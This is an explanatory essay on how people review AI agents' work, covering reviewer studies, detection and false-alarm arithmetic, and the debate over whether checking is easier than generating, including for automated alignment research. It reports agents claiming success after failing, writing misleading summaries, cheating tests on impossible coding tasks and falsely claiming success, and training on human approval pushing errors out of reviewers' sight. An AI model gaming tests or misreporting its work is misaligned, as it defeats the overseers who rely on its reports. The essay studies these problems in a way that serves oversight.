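# The expertise needed to check AI agents' work, and where future reviewers will come from

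## What does a reviewer of an AI agent's work have to do?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human input between steps. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A user types a request, perhaps for a sales forecast or a change to a payroll program, and minutes or hours later the agent returns what looks like finished work. Sometimes it is finished, but agents also misread requests, skip sources, invent details and report success after failing, so someone has to decide whether the work is fit to use.

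A reviewer checks an AI agent's output and may accept, correct or reject it. Checking, which engineers often call verification, means finding out whether the output meets its purpose, including requirements that nobody wrote down. Editors, auditors and senior engineers have long checked other people's work, and most of them learned how by first doing that work themselves. Agents produce more for reviewers to check, and they also take over some of the tasks on which future reviewers used to practise.

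### What an agent hands over

The reviewer usually receives the finished work (such as code, a spreadsheet or a filled shopping cart), a log of the steps the agent took, and the agent's own summary. These can contradict one another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that operates a web browser. One participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, which listed three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

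An agent's summary can also be wrong, so a reviewer who reads only the summary can miss mistakes in the work. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents, gives the example of a summary that describes how the agent found a product meeting every condition, when the agent had never applied the right filters and had missed a product that qualified.

Reading the whole log is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of work. Logs include every abandoned search and failed click, and usually nothing marks the steps that mattered. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, describes human reading of long logs as exhausting and error-prone, based on its authors' experience rather than a measurement. Still, the log can hold evidence that the artefact lacks. For example, an agent may pass an automated check despite skipping a validation step it was supposed to run, and only the log will show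 the omission.

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) sorts how people review an agent's work into three habits. In an output check they inspect the final result, in a workflow check they inspect the steps, and in a cross-check they compare sources, for instance by checking the output against the request or rerunning a step. The choice mattered in one of the study's tasks, where the agent had to update a spreadsheet of reviews. It read the existing entries but never used them to filter out old reviews before writing. This was hard to see in the finished spreadsheet, but a display of the workflow showed the missing connection between the two steps.

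### The four parts of review

Whatever the material, the reviewer has to work out what the requester wanted, find the faults, judge how serious they are, and decide what to do with the work. A data science case shows all four steps. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals an agent and a task that a large company had used to test job applicants. The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave, so that the company could judge whether the feature was worth engineering time. The dataset did not record who had left, a gap mentioned in the written instructions.

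When the agent gets its instructions in a single prompt, it invents a stand-in for "left the company" from columns in the data, then predicts that stand-in from the same columns. If it defines a leaver as anyone with low meeting hours, for example, then low meeting hours will predict leaving almost perfectly, because the model is recovering the agent's own rule. The reported accuracy is about 90% or more, but it doesn't measure how well the model predicts who actually leaves. Data scientists call this fault label leakage.

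A reviewer who has worked out that the prediction must be sound enough to guide an investment has reason to ask where the label came from. To find the leak, the reviewer has to trace how the code constructs the label. The reviewer then has to recognize that the leak invalidates the whole prototype, whereas a mislabelled chart would take a minute to fix, and send the work back even if it looks complete.

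Working out what the requester wanted can be hard, because the requester may not know yet. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants changed their idea of a correct answer while the agent was working, and some revised the plan after seeing its "final" answer. A specification written in advance would not have settled what counted as a fault in their tasks.

An agent's mistake is more serious the further its harm spreads and the longer it stays hidden. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), a working developer's account of months spent supervising coding agents, sorts their mistakes on roughly this basis. Code that does not run wastes some of the developer's time but rarely affects anyone else. A fix that treats only the symptom causes problems for colleagues later, as when the agent raised a memory limit instead of asking why the program needed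 so much memory. Needlessly duplicated code works at first but makes the software harder to change months later. The developer reports that catching misread requirements took attention rather than special experience, but that more than 20 years of programming mattered most for catching the faults that take longest to show. This is one person's account from March 2025, and agents have improved a good deal since, so it is better evidence about the kinds of faults agents introduce than about how often they occur now.

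The reviewer's last task is to decide, which takes authority as well as judgment. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late or has no power to stop anything. A reviewer can only document the damage if the agent's change is already live and cannot be undone.

### Which faults a reviewer can see

An agent can put something wrong into its output (an error of commission) or leave out something that belongs there (an error of omission). Errors of omission are usually harder to notice because there is nothing on the page to look at. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also asked the agent to list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website. In most of the failed runs, the agent did not scroll to the site's appetiser section, although the section's heading was on the screen. Every item on such a list can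 be correct, so only a reviewer who knows the site or checks it will find out that the list is incomplete.

Faults also differ in what a reviewer needs to spot them. Some are visible in the output, such as a column total that does not match its rows or a heading with no text under it. Others require outside knowledge. In one task in *From Review to Reuse*, a CV gave a fictional place as the applicant's location, and the agent accepted it as a valid European one. A reviewer would notice the error only if they knew, or checked, that the place does not exist.

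Which of these two kinds a fault belongs to depends on the reader. Label leakage is in a sense fully visible, since the code that builds the label sits in the notebook a few cells above the code that predicts it. A data scientist may notice that the model's inputs include the data used to build the label, while someone who has never built a predictive model sees two blocks of working code and a high score.

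Automated checks reveal some faults to everybody. A compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, rejects certain mistakes, and a test can run the software and compare the result with the expected one. But a passing test suite, as Jarmak notes, establishes only that the tested behaviour passed under the tested conditions, and tests that an agent generates can repeat the mistaken assumptions in its code. If a program retries failed payments, for example, a reviewer would want to know whether the retries ever stop and whether two copies of the program could charge the same customer twice. If nobody thought to test for the double charge, the suite can pass even though the program has that fault.

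### Detection and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a reviewer finds faults. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer catches (in experiments, often the share of errors that researchers planted). The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Both are needed because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect detection rate.

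Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 20 of them flawed, and two reviewers each check all of them. Each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of the sound outputs. Reviewer A detects 80% of the flawed ones, and reviewer B detects 40%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs caught (of 20) | 16 | 8 |
| Sound outputs rejected (of 80) | 8 | 8 |
| Outputs accepted | 76 | 84 |
| Flawed outputs among those accepted | 4 | 12 |
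| Flawed share of accepted work | about 5% | about 14% |

With no review at all the share would be 20%, so B's effort removes less than a third of the problem and A's removes about three quarters. In general, if *f* is the share of outputs that are flawed, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false alarm rate, the flawed share of accepted work is

*f*(1 − *d*) / [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)].

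An employer would have trouble seeing that A is the better reviewer. B approves more work and delays less, so counting approvals would favour B, and the eight extra flawed outputs that B lets through may not cause trouble for months. The table also treats all flaws as equal, so a reviewer who catches many trivial errors but misses one ruinous one would look better in it than they should.

The two reviewers still differ when agents improve. If only 5 outputs in 100 are flawed and the reviewers' rates stay the same, the flawed share of accepted work falls to about 1% under A and 3% under B. But roughly 70% of the work A rejects is now sound, up from a third. The number of false alarms also grows with volume. Jarmak calculates that a 1% false alarm rate produces one false alarm in 100 harmless actions and 10,000 in a million. Reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong have a reason to look less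 hard, and if they do, their detection rate will fall.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. It can make even a reviewer with all the necessary skill catch fewer errors. Jarmak cites a 2024 pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe, though no more frequent. It is unknown whether the same is true for people reviewing software.

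### Skill, job grade and time

An expert is someone with a lot of skill in the task at hand, and a novice is someone with little, however senior they are in their career. Among the 20 professionals whom Ma and colleagues studied, 5 of the 11 seniors counted as novices at the data-science task, including a software engineer with more than ten years in the role, while 2 of the 9 juniors counted as experts. These classifications rest on participants' ratings of their own experience and confidence, and the sample comes from one company, so the proportions do not generalise. But such mismatches are to be expected whenever agents let people take on work outside their own field, as when a senior lawyer who might be a novice at spreadsheet modelling reviews an agent's spreadsheet model.

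Skill is also different from time spent. One expert in the same study, a data scientist with over a decade in the job, handed the task to three helper agents, chose not to read their intermediate steps and ran out of time before reviewing the result, so he never used his skill to check the work. A novice can spend an afternoon on a notebook with a leaked label and still be reassured by the 90% score. Extra time helps reviewers find faults that require only attention, but it helps much less with faults that require outside knowledge.

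Experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which is skill that is hard to write down and is gained through practice and contact with other experts. In *The role of developer skills in agentic coding*, an agent attributed a failed build to one setting, but the developer recognised almost at once that a set of files had been prepared for the wrong type of processor, having met that problem many times before. Meeting such problems is much of skill formation, the process by which a novice learns to do and judge a kind of work. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through disuse. Bainbridge described the danger in 1983 for operators of industrial plants, who were supposed to step in when automation failed but had lost touch with the process because automation ran it the rest of the time. Jarmak applies the idea to people overseeing software agents, but notes that this is an analogy and that nobody has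 measured the effect there.

### How much there is to check

Agents now do a lot of work, at least in software. In September 2026 they started 110 million pull requests (proposed changes to code) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. That was over 40% of all pull requests that month and about six times the number in March, according to GitHub's annual survey, as reported in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. GitHub hosts hobby projects as well as paid work, so this overstates the professional share.

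Evidence from inside firms suggests that AI agents add to reviewers' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools and found that once the firms began using agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code updates needed revision. There is less data outside software. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write. Anthropic sells these agents and uses them far more than most employers do, so its figure isn't typical, though it may be an early sign of what other employers will face. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed adults, 20% said that AI now handles at least one task they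 used to hand to a coworker or contractor.

Nobody can read all of this work closely, so it matters who reviews it. If checking work is easier than doing it, as many people assume, employers could give much of the reviewing to novices. But if review takes an expert, who will have that expertise in ten years, when agents do the tasks that juniors once learned from? Some employers are already hiring fewer juniors.

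## When does checking work take as much skill as doing it?

Checking work can be easier than doing it because it takes less time or because it takes less skill, and people often confuse the two. An accountant may need only an hour to check accounts that took a week to prepare, but the employer still needs an accountant. Employers could hand review to novices only if checking also took less skill.

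### The case that checking is easier

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, made a broad case that evaluating work is easier than producing it, which he called "generation". His plan depended on this because he hoped that AI systems would do much of the research on getting AI to do what people intend, while people evaluated the results.

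He finds this pattern in many places. Football fans can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Companies spend far less time evaluating employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be close to random.

His figures come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that ran an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. The committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which is only modestly better than the 62% or so expected if each had accepted a random quarter of the papers. Some of that agreement could also come from a shared blind spot, but the reviews did provide real information about the papers for about a hundredth of the effort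 of writing them. NeurIPS reviewers are mostly researchers who write such papers themselves, so the experiment shows that checking takes less time than writing, but not whether a less skilled reader could have done it.

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, includes some examples where checking takes less skill than doing the work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no effort to check, and any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, though a team of engineers needed years to build it. Wei also lists tasks where the advantage shrinks or reverses. Following somebody else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. It takes seconds to propose a diet of bison and broccoli but years to find out whether it is good for people.

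Much of this draws on an idea from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can also solve quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. More exactly, a yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly.

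The certificate for the question "does this sudoku have a solution?" is a filled grid. The checker looks for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, then compares the grid with the printed clues. A puzzle with 30 clues has 51 empty cells, and there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, a 49-digit number. Good solving methods skip nearly all of these, and a computer solves an ordinary sudoku almost instantly. But as grids get larger, every known method eventually becomes impractically slow, while checking stays fast. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly by any method, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

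### Problems picked for being easy to check

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks people infer too much from this. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), he points out that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The theory therefore supports only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when solutions are easy to check.

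His counterexample uses programs that halt, which means they eventually stop instead of running forever. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly check, for every program, whether it halts.

A commenter replied that a judge can reject work that is hard to check and ask for work that is easy to check. Suppose the judge asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches. Confirming its height would take very precise instruments, but a person can easily make a twelve-inch pile, so the judge can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, if someone submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one, the judge doesn't need to settle whether it will halt and can ask for a program that obviously does.

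Another commenter's example shows how much this can help. A semiprime is a number made by multiplying two primes. Making one is easy, but checking a large one means finding its factors, which can be extremely hard. A checker who tries the primes in order has to test 24 of them to find a factor of 8,633. If the maker also supplies the factors, 89 and 97, the checker only has to multiply them and confirm that both are prime. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by the computer scientists Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, proves a similar result for software, where finding true statements about a program's behaviour is harder than checking statements already supplied.

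Wentworth replied that asking again works badly against an adversary, by which he means any process that searches for work the judge will wrongly accept. The judge may then be wrong even about cases that don't look borderline. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence.

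The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. Judges can also get help, and while finding a security hole in a large program is very hard, confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. After looking at some results of a contest for C programs that conceal malicious behaviour, the commenter thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

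I think both sides are right here about different claims, and a little notation separates them. — 

Let *D* be the set of situations that a piece of work has to handle:

- The work is faulty if there is some *x* in *D* on which it fails.
- The work is sound if, for every *x* in *D*, it does not fail.

One example of an error is enough to show that work is faulty, and a reviewer can often confirm an example without being able to find it. To accept the work, the reviewer has to judge that it is right in every case, which takes more than a single example. As another commenter put it, people can keep fixing the problems an AI system points out without ever having reason to believe that none remain.

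Asking for a clearer answer also requires the reviewer to notice that the answer is unclear. A commenter on Wentworth's later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) separates outputs that a reviewer doubts from those the reviewer wrongly trusts. The doubted outputs are fairly safe, because the reviewer can reject them or ask questions. In Ma and colleagues' employee-departure task, a novice looking at 90% accuracy had no obvious reason to ask anything.

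Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts from a comic video in which a client asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some of them in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that the request makes no sense. Wentworth expects this kind of ignorance to be the main limit on delegating work that people could not do themselves. He says trial and error will not fix it, because a client who can't tell that something went wrong won't know to correct it. But he thinks a client who understands somewhat more will usually do somewhat better.

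A reviewer of that post defends the older intuition, arguing that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise somebody who solved a hard problem could never convince anyone else. Leike makes a similar argument. It is a good one, but it applies mainly to discoveries, such as a proof that many mathematicians can follow but would never have found. Much of what agents produce is routine professional work, where the difficult part is knowing which method suits the case, and a reviewer needs to know that too.

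### What sets the skill a reviewer needs

The dispute leaves four questions about a task: whether a complete test exists, whether somebody has written down the requirements, whether faults are visible in the output, and whether the maker can produce the work in a form that is easy to check.

A complete test accepts all sound work and rejects all flawed work. Wei observes that people can often build a nearly complete test in advance. Anyone with an answer key can mark a mathematics competition, and anyone with enough test cases can check a short program without reading it. Novices can then do the checking, but someone skilled has to write the test first. The employer pays for that skill once instead of at every review, so the saving grows with each repeat of the task, and there is none if the task comes up only once.

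The builders of Terminal-Bench, a set of hard, realistic command-line tasks for testing AI agents, have a useful rule of thumb for written requirements. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) imagines two experts who each read a task description and write a program to check the answers. If the description is good enough, any answer that passes one program should pass the other. Few requests at work would meet this standard. Wentworth gives the example of hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Software can prove that code meets a specification, but he expects that writing a precise enough specification would take at least as much work as writing the code.

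Buyers and reviewers can only catch faults they can observe. Leike concedes that low-quality nutritional supplements often flood the market because buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them. Wentworth thinks most goods are a bit like this. He suspects that if he researched his own keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find defects he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. He admits that testing this would be costly, and one commenter reports mostly discovering hidden virtues in popular products instead. The claim about goods in general is therefore unproven, but supplements show that people can use a product every day and still be unable to judge it.

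The form of the work matters because, as a commenter on Wentworth's post observes, a maker can stay within what they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever arrives. Reviewers can reduce this disadvantage by insisting on simple code, small changes or a worked explanation, but they need the authority to refuse work and must know which form would expose the faults they care about.

### Four tasks

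| Task | Complete test | Written requirements | Visible faults | Form that is easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | The filled grid |
| Code with a full test suite | Only for the behaviour tested | Only those the tests cover | When a test fails | Often, if the code is simple |
| Statistical analysis | Rarely | In part | Often not | In part, with shared code and a plan fixed in advance |
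| Alignment research | Only for narrow measures | In part, and experts disagree | Often not | For some experiments and proofs |

The sudoku meets every condition, and a child who can't solve the puzzle can still check it.

A reviewer can easily see whether code passes its tests, but even a "full" test suite rarely covers every possible input. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. Programmers therefore test a sample, and choosing a good one requires some idea of where the program might go wrong. Trying out Wei's website is also an incomplete check. A layperson can see that photos load and messages arrive, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

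Tests can also reject correct work. Bercovich describes tests written to match the author's own solution, which fail any other correct approach, and tests that check for a particular software library that the task never required. So a novice can run a good test suite, but judging whether the suite is good takes someone who understands the task.

Statistical analysis meets few of the conditions. In *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, Feng and Liu (2026) argue that checking whether an analysis suits the data takes the same statistical knowledge as choosing the analysis. They also claim that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning. This second claim is less convincing. They offer no measurements for it, and it probably overstates the time reviewing takes relative to writing in many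 cases, since authors also spend hours on dead ends that reviewers never see.

Suppose an agent analyses a drug trial with 40 patients, half of whom took the drug, and each patient has ten blood-pressure readings. The agent treats the 400 readings as if they came from 400 people. Readings from the same patient resemble each other, so they carry less information than readings from 400 people would. If the correlation between two readings from the same patient is 0.5, the true standard error is larger than the reported one by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 2.3. An effect that the agent reports as three standard errors from zero is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. If the drug did nothing, chance would produce an effect at least three standard errors from zero about three times in 1,000, but it would produce one at least 1.3 standard errors from zero about one time in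 five.

Suppose an AI agent analyzes patient data and treats several readings from the same patient as independent. The code runs without errors and the table of results looks normal. A statistician who sees that there are several readings per patient may find the mistake in a minute, far less time than the analysis took. A reviewer who has never learned about repeated measurements could spend a day on it and find nothing.

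The skill needed to check alignment research varies a great deal. At the easy end, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, that try to fix one known failure at a time, such as deception or a tendency to flatter users. Benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix worked, so almost anyone could read the result. It takes much more skill to judge whether a better score on a deception benchmark means the model is honest when nobody is testing it.

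### Why agents' mistakes may be hard to find

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, think this harder kind of judgment could go badly wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which agents do more and more of the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. The researchers leave aside deliberate sabotage by the agents and worry about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. They argue that agents' errors on these tasks will be harder to find than human researchers' errors, for four reasons.

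Optimisation pressure is the most general of these. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes that people notice but not the ones they miss. In a made-up example, an agent's work contains 10 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%, so they catch 10 of the 20. Training then removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, leaving 1 obvious error and 9 subtle ones. The agent now makes half as many errors, but the number that get past review has fallen only from 10 to about 8. The detection rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before. This example assumes that training creates no new subtle errors, but Bowkis and colleagues think it could make errors progressively harder to spot.

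Agents may also make mistakes that people would not make, so a reviewer's experience with human work is less useful. In one of the paper's examples, an agent testing whether a model schemes puts the word "scheming" in the test's file name, which reveals to the model that it is being tested. The mistake is easy to correct, but a reviewer might not think to look for it.

The remaining two reasons are more specific to research on very capable systems. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all. And because agents share training data and often the same underlying model, their results may be wrong together. Suppose ten papers all conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If those chances are independent, the odds that all ten are wrong are about one in ten million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false,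 the odds are one in five. A reviewer could check each paper competently and still miss this. (The paper's introduction adds a fifth reason, the sheer volume of research that agents can produce.)

The argument rests mostly on reasoning, with some examples of current failures. The models' own developers report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these figures show that agents produce misleading work, but not yet that reviewers miss it.

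Optimisation pressure and unfamiliar mistakes should also matter in ordinary work, wherever developers train agents on human approval. But most employers can rely on mistakes coming to light while they can still be corrected, a safeguard that alignment researchers may lack. If an agent's change to a payroll program is wrong, some employee will eventually complain about their pay. By contrast, a dangerous AI system wrongly judged safe could do its damage before anybody can correct the mistake.

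### Sorting research by how people can evaluate it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he sorts research by how it can be evaluated, regardless of the talent needed to produce it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a measure of how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, researchers have to interpret experiments and choose the next one, but further experiments and mathematics can show that they were wrong. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much thinking about the future, people can only think and argue, without ever seeing the answer. Relativity took a lot of thought, but it was not conceptual research by this definition because physicists could test its predictions.

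Carlsmith thinks that much alignment research is normal science, and that people have a good record of evaluating normal science. He would automate this research first, then use the results to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues are less reassured by the record. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an "aether" until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. They could correct the mistake because being wrong for a while wasn't disastrous. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Carlsmith agrees that judging whether a whole system is safe is partly conceptual work.

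Carlsmith hardly differs from Bowkis and colleagues on the skill that checking requires. He relies on the good record of scientists judging work in their own fields, such as physics and biology. He doubts that a huge team of average online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the job were split into small parts and AI systems debated the details for them. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that experts can supervise easily and non-experts can't, which assumes that such tasks are common enough to find.

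Carlsmith also distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People reviewing a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to do it well, and they don't check for every way it could be misleading. They have less such evidence about an agent. Reviewing an agent's paper could therefore take more skill than reviewing an identical one by a trusted colleague. Examples from human work, including the NeurIPS figures, may make the job look easier than it is.

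### When knowing the field is not enough

Each task in the Terminal-Bench benchmark needs instructions, a working solution and a program that checks answers, and a reviewer has to decide whether the whole task is sound. In an earlier round of reviewing, the benchmark's builders assigned reviewers at random. According to Bercovich, these reviewers were good and had built tasks themselves, so they could point out untidy instructions or missing details. But they often could not tell whether the underlying idea was any good, and tidying a broken task did not fix it. Reviewers from outside a task's field could also mistake technical-sounding work for good work.

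Bercovich now wants reviewers who could solve the task themselves and have also built a task before. He says experts in a field are very good at finding problems but can rarely certify that a task is correct. To certify one, a reviewer also has to foresee the many legitimate ways an agent might reach the answer and the ways it might get credit without doing the work. A chemist, for example, may never have had to think about either. Some tasks took an author and a reviewer well over forty hours combined.

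This is one contributor's account of one project, and building tests for agents is harder than most office work. But it is consistent with the idea that ruling out faults takes broader expertise than finding one. A chemist needs only chemistry to spot a wrong reaction, but anyone who accepts the task has to vouch for everything in it. Checking work of this kind may take even more skill than doing it.

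The claim that checking work takes skill comparable to doing it is therefore false for sudoku and for narrow, fully specified work that comes with a trustworthy test. It is largely true for statistical analysis, code whose important requirements nobody has tested, and research that people have to interpret. A reviewer with comparable skill knows what the work has to get right and how it tends to go wrong, but might not have been able to produce it as quickly or think of it at all.

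Most real jobs mix the two kinds, and whoever approves the whole job needs enough skill to check the hardest part. A novice can confirm that a new payroll program adds correctly but still be unfit to approve it if nobody wrote down how the firm treats overtime during sick leave. Better agents may not reduce the need for skilled reviewers much. Wei argues that AI systems are easiest to train on tasks that are easy to verify. If he is right, agents will improve fastest at the parts novices could have checked, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be in the parts that need an expert.

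## How well do novices and experts catch errors in AI work?

In experiments, experts usually catch more of an agent's errors than novices do, as we would expect if checking most professional work takes skill. But the gap is often small, and some errors get past nearly everyone. Most of these experiments have only 10 to 30 participants, so the exact percentages matter less than the kinds of error people miss.

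### Building a model with an agent

Ma and colleagues' employee-departure task is a useful test because all 20 participants had the same data, agent and time limit of 30 minutes. There were five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and thought aloud as they worked. Eight counted as experts and 12 as novices, based on how they rated their own data-science skills. Job applicants given the same task had several days to do it, without AI.

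The agent's usual mistake was label leakage, which can make a useless model look perfect. Suppose a firm has eight employees and no record of who left. The agent labels anyone who does more than eight hours of after-hours work a week as a leaver, which makes three leavers. It then trains a model that has after-hours work among its inputs. The model learns the eight-hour cutoff and matches all eight labels, so its measured accuracy is 100%. But suppose only one of those three people actually left, and so did one of the other five. The model's predictions are then right for only five of the eight employees, while guessing that nobody leaves would be right for six.

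Some repairs look sound but don't work. An agent might combine after-hours work and meeting time into a "burnout score", use the score to create the label, and then delete the score from the model's inputs. If after-hours work and meeting time are still among the inputs, the model can reconstruct the score. Ma and colleagues gave no credit for this repair but accepted models that used data from earlier weeks to predict a label from a later week. Even for those models, nobody can know how well they predict real departures without a record of who left.

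Fifteen participants got as far as training a model. Eleven of the models leaked, 7 of the 9 trained by novices and 4 of the 6 trained by experts, and none of those 11 people noticed. One more leak among the experts would have made their rate higher than the novices' rate, so we can't conclude from these numbers that experts are better at avoiding leaks.

Only two people showed in later questioning that they had seen the problem. Both were expert data scientists, one in a senior grade and one in a junior grade. Two novices also ended up with models that had no leakage, but they may have been lucky, because no novice recognised the circularity when asked about it.

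Experts understood what they had made better than novices did. The researchers asked which model the participant had built, what the label consisted of, which columns the model used, whether the data contained a real label, and whether the model leaked. Among the 18 people who got far enough to answer, experts scored 51% on average and novices 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, while some had the highest scores in the study. Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the data recorded who had left, although the written instructions stated that it didn't.

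The low-scoring experts had left nearly everything to the agent. Participants who understood their work had explored the data themselves, split the task into steps and questioned the agent's choices, which took time. The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the other eleven. The junior data scientist who spotted the leak answered every question correctly but finished only an eighth of the notebook. Two novice designers scored zero on understanding but handed in complete notebooks, so a manager who saw only the notebooks might well have preferred their work.

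Some novices put effort into checking the agents' work and still did poorly. One read the agent's output line by line, and another kept reading while admitting that she could not "really pick out issues". Their notebooks each scored 38% for validity, below the novices' average of 50%. Two other novices had agents criticise their own or each other's work. Both novices finished everything the instructions asked for, but neither noticed that the model leaked.

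Novices also overestimated how closely they would supervise the agent. Before the session, everyone rated on a five-point scale how much people should stay involved when agents do their usual work. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more. The experts' ratings about matched their actual involvement on average. Participants who trusted AI more at the start also felt more confident in their finished notebooks, but those notebooks were no better than anyone else's. Asking people whether they checked the work, or how sure they are of it, may therefore reveal little about how well they checked it.

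### Errors that nobody caught

To test reviewing directly, Ma and colleagues then had everyone review a second analysis without AI. It was about which employees had adopted Copilot and whether they spent their time differently from others. The researchers had planted eight errors in it, five in both a written plan and a finished notebook, and three only in the notebook.

| Planted error | Participants who caught it (of 20) |
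|---|---|
| Removes people who never used Copilot, so nobody can calculate an adoption rate | 14 |
| Measures adoption in only one way | 12 |
| Compares departments but ignores job level | 12 |
| Offers managers a bar chart of correlations | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a finding | 5 |
| Scales the chart so that tiny correlations look large | 3 |
| Describes data cleaning that the code doesn't do | 0 |
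| Never says that the correlations were close to zero | 0 |

Participants caught 54 of a possible 160 errors, or about 34%. They caught 51% of the first five errors in the table, which a reviewer can find by reading the text and thinking about whether the approach makes sense. But they caught only 5% of the other three, which a reviewer can find only by comparing what the analysis claims with the code or the numbers.

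Some of these comparisons take little knowledge. In the last error, the correlations were about −0.005, which means there was practically no relationship between using Copilot and how people spent their time. The text beside them explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean, but not that these were neither high nor meaningfully negative. All eight experts missed this, though many people with a basic statistics course could see it if they looked at the number.

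Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The participants came from one company, rated their own expertise and did one type of task. The time limit probably made leaks more common, since some people might have found the fault with another hour. Participants also had to direct the agent while reviewing its work, whereas a colleague given the finished notebook could spend the whole half hour looking for faults. But most planted errors went unnoticed in a separate review session, so the double role can't be the whole explanation.

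### Business users who knew there were mistakes

Novices may miss errors because they assume the AI is right, an explanation that Virk and Liu (2025) tried to rule out in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. Their ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development and used marketing data at work, but had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each reviewed eight AI-written analyses of a fictional television company's sales. A note on every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best reviewers would get a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay. Participants also had to restate the AI's method in their own words, so they couldn't skip the reading.

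They found a wide range of real flaws, including technical ones, but didn't catch any of them consistently. Many flaws were found by only one person, and each person missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI had to estimate the extra sales from choosing the best price between $800 and $1,200. It tested only $1,000, and five of the ten people didn't notice.

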